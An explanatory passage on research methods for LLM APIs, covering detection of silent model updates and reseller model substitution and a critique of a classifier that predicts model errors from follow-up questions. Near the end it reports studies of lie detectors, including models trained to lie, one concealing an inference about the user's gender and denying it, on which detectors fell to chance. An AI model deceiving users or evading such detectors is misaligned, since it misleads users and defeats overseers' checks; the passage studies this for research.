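An experimenter who tests a closed model in March and again in May can't be sure it is the same model. Sam and colleagues' results suggest how much this could matter. On the 70B Llama's answers to SQuAD, a classifier trained on that model's own replies had an AUC of 0.89, while one trained on the 8B model's replies had 0.83. When the transfer was from the 3B model to the 8B model, the AUC dropped from 0.95 to 0.84.

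Providers sometimes change a model's behavior by accident. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs made Claude's answers worse, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). At the peak, they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. An experiment run during those weeks would have mixed normal and degraded answers, with no sign of which were which.

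More can change when researchers use a product built around a model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code, its programming tool, in March and April 2026, none of which affected the API. The company lowered the default reasoning effort, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning, and a new line in the system prompt told the model to write less. That line lowered the score on one internal evaluation by 3%.

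To measure how often such things happen, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for over four months. (An endpoint is one model as served by one provider.) They recorded the log probabilities of the first token of each response. These fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so they averaged each token's values over 24 requests and compared neighboring periods:

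S = (1/m) · Σ_i |ā_i − ā′_i|

where ā_i and ā′_i are the two averages for token i and m is the number of tokens. In tests on open models, a measure of this kind could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

The researchers found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that rate, a three-month study of one endpoint would have about a 19% chance of encountering at least one. But the rate varied greatly among providers, and 34 of the suspected changes were in open models. The researchers found none in OpenAI's 19 endpoints, although Microsoft's cloud service appeared to change its version of GPT-4o once. They asked several providers about suspected changes, and none confirmed or explained any.

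Most endpoints don't return log probabilities, so *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that needs only the output. It looks for prompts that make a model at temperature 0 begin its answer sometimes with one word and sometimes with another, because the two words' scores are almost tied. A very small change in either score breaks the tie. If an update raises one score by 0.01, that word becomes e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other at a temperature of 0.001.

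The researchers sent five such prompts to 53 endpoints, taking three samples of each per day for 23 days, and found lasting changes in eight endpoints. One provider's public changelog confirmed one of the changes, a redirect of requests from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Eight out of 53 isn't an estimate of how often closed models change in general, because the researchers chose inexpensive endpoints, many of which served open models. The method also needs a low temperature and a visible first token, so it is poorly suited to models that fix the temperature at 1.0 or hide their reasoning.

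Resellers are a greater risk. Researchers in countries where OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't sell access often buy it from third parties. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints from three of them. Eleven endpoints failed a test that identifies models by their responses. On medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own interface and about 37% through the resellers. The researchers caution that a failed identification is evidence, but not proof, that a reseller substituted another model, and that poor scores alone could have other causes.

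Stronger tests exist for open models. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compares an endpoint's answers with those of a genuine copy that the tester runs locally. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) also scores the responses locally. It detected the substitution of 10% of responses with a few hundred requests, and false alarms stayed within the test's accepted limit on all 26 ordinary, honest endpoints. Nobody outside OpenAI can run a genuine copy of GPT-6 Astra, and for closed models like it, the only reference is usually earlier answers from the provider's own endpoint.

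Researchers can keep model updates from skewing a comparison by running its conditions side by side. If they test one wording in March and another in May, an update in April could account for the whole difference. If they alternate the two wordings within the same hours, any update would affect both. Repeating a fixed set of control questions at the start and end of a study would catch large changes, though probably not an edit as mild as the "cautious assistant" prompt.

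### What the classifier may be detecting

A high AUC is doubtful evidence that models can detect their own errors and will report them if asked in enough ways. The 40 questions that GPT-4 generated include "Can you create images?" and "Do you use encryption to secure data?", which have nothing to do with whether 18 is the right answer.

A model's reply to a follow-up question can help a classifier predict errors even when the reply is false. Suppose a model often gets recent events wrong, and the word "latest" in a question also makes it more likely to say "yes" when asked whether it has access to real-time data. The classifier will learn to associate this "yes" with errors and will predict them correctly, although the claim is false and the model has not detected any error in its answer.

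To test how much the choice of questions matters, Sam and colleagues replaced the follow-ups with sentences of unrelated prose, such as one about winds in an ancient forest. The follow-ups usually predicted errors better, but the model's responses to the unrelated sentences were still informative. Having GPT-4 write a more varied set of questions didn't reliably help, but adding more questions did, with diminishing returns. For Llama 3 8B on SQuAD, five to ten questions gave an AUC of about 0.90, and the full set gave 0.95.

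Sam and colleagues do not report two controls that would help show whether the replies reveal anything particular to the model. The first is a classifier given only the text of the question and answer. Choo and colleagues found that such classifiers came fairly close to internal probes in their study of user requests. The second is to ask a second model the follow-up questions. If Llama's replies about GPT-4o-mini's answers predicted GPT-4o-mini's errors just as well, the method would be measuring something like the difficulty of the question.

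The transfer tests suggest that part of what the classifier learns is specific to a dataset. For Llama 3 70B on SQuAD, the classifier using follow-up questions had an AUC of 0.89 when trained on answers from SQuAD, but only 0.79 when trained on answers from Natural Questions. That is barely above the 0.78 from asking the model whether it was correct. When trained on SQuAD and tested on Natural Questions, the classifier did much better, with an AUC of 0.90.

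To detect lies, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*, asked a model unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie and trained a classifier on the probabilities of its replies. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested a detector of this type on newer models and reported an AUC of 0.76 on lies told in pursuit of a goal.

Cooney and colleagues first prompted 31 open models to lie about facts they knew. The detector worked on these lies and tended to work better on more capable models. They then trained 13 models to lie without such a prompt. One assumed that the user was a woman, stated this in its reasoning, and denied it when asked. Detectors of these kinds had scored balanced accuracies above 0.80 on the original models when those were prompted to lie. On the trained models, the detector and an older internal probe fell to 0.50 and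 0.52, where 0.50 is chance.

One explanation is that the detector was mostly responding to the instruction to lie, which was still in the prompt when the model answered the unrelated questions. Sam and colleagues' test with sabotaged system prompts has the same weakness, since the harmful instruction was also in the prompt during the follow-up questions.

### Predicting an error and explaining it

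A company can use the classifier to choose which answers to check without knowing what it detects. It could send the lowest-scoring answers to a person, as long as its questions resemble those used in training and the model hasn't changed since. How much work this saves depends on the task. Of the Llama 3 70B answers on CommonsenseQA that the classifier flagged as wrong, 95% were wrong. For the 8B model on BoolQ, only 45% of the flagged answers were wrong.

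The weights don't explain the errors, and Sam and colleagues say they treat the replies as abstract inputs, not as explanations. If a model gets a word problem wrong, a low probability of "yes" to "Are you certain?" doesn't show whether the model misread "half as many" or multiplied incorrectly. To find out, the experimenter could replace "half as many" with the actual number and leave the rest of the problem unchanged. If the model then answers correctly in repeated trials, the phrase probably caused the error.
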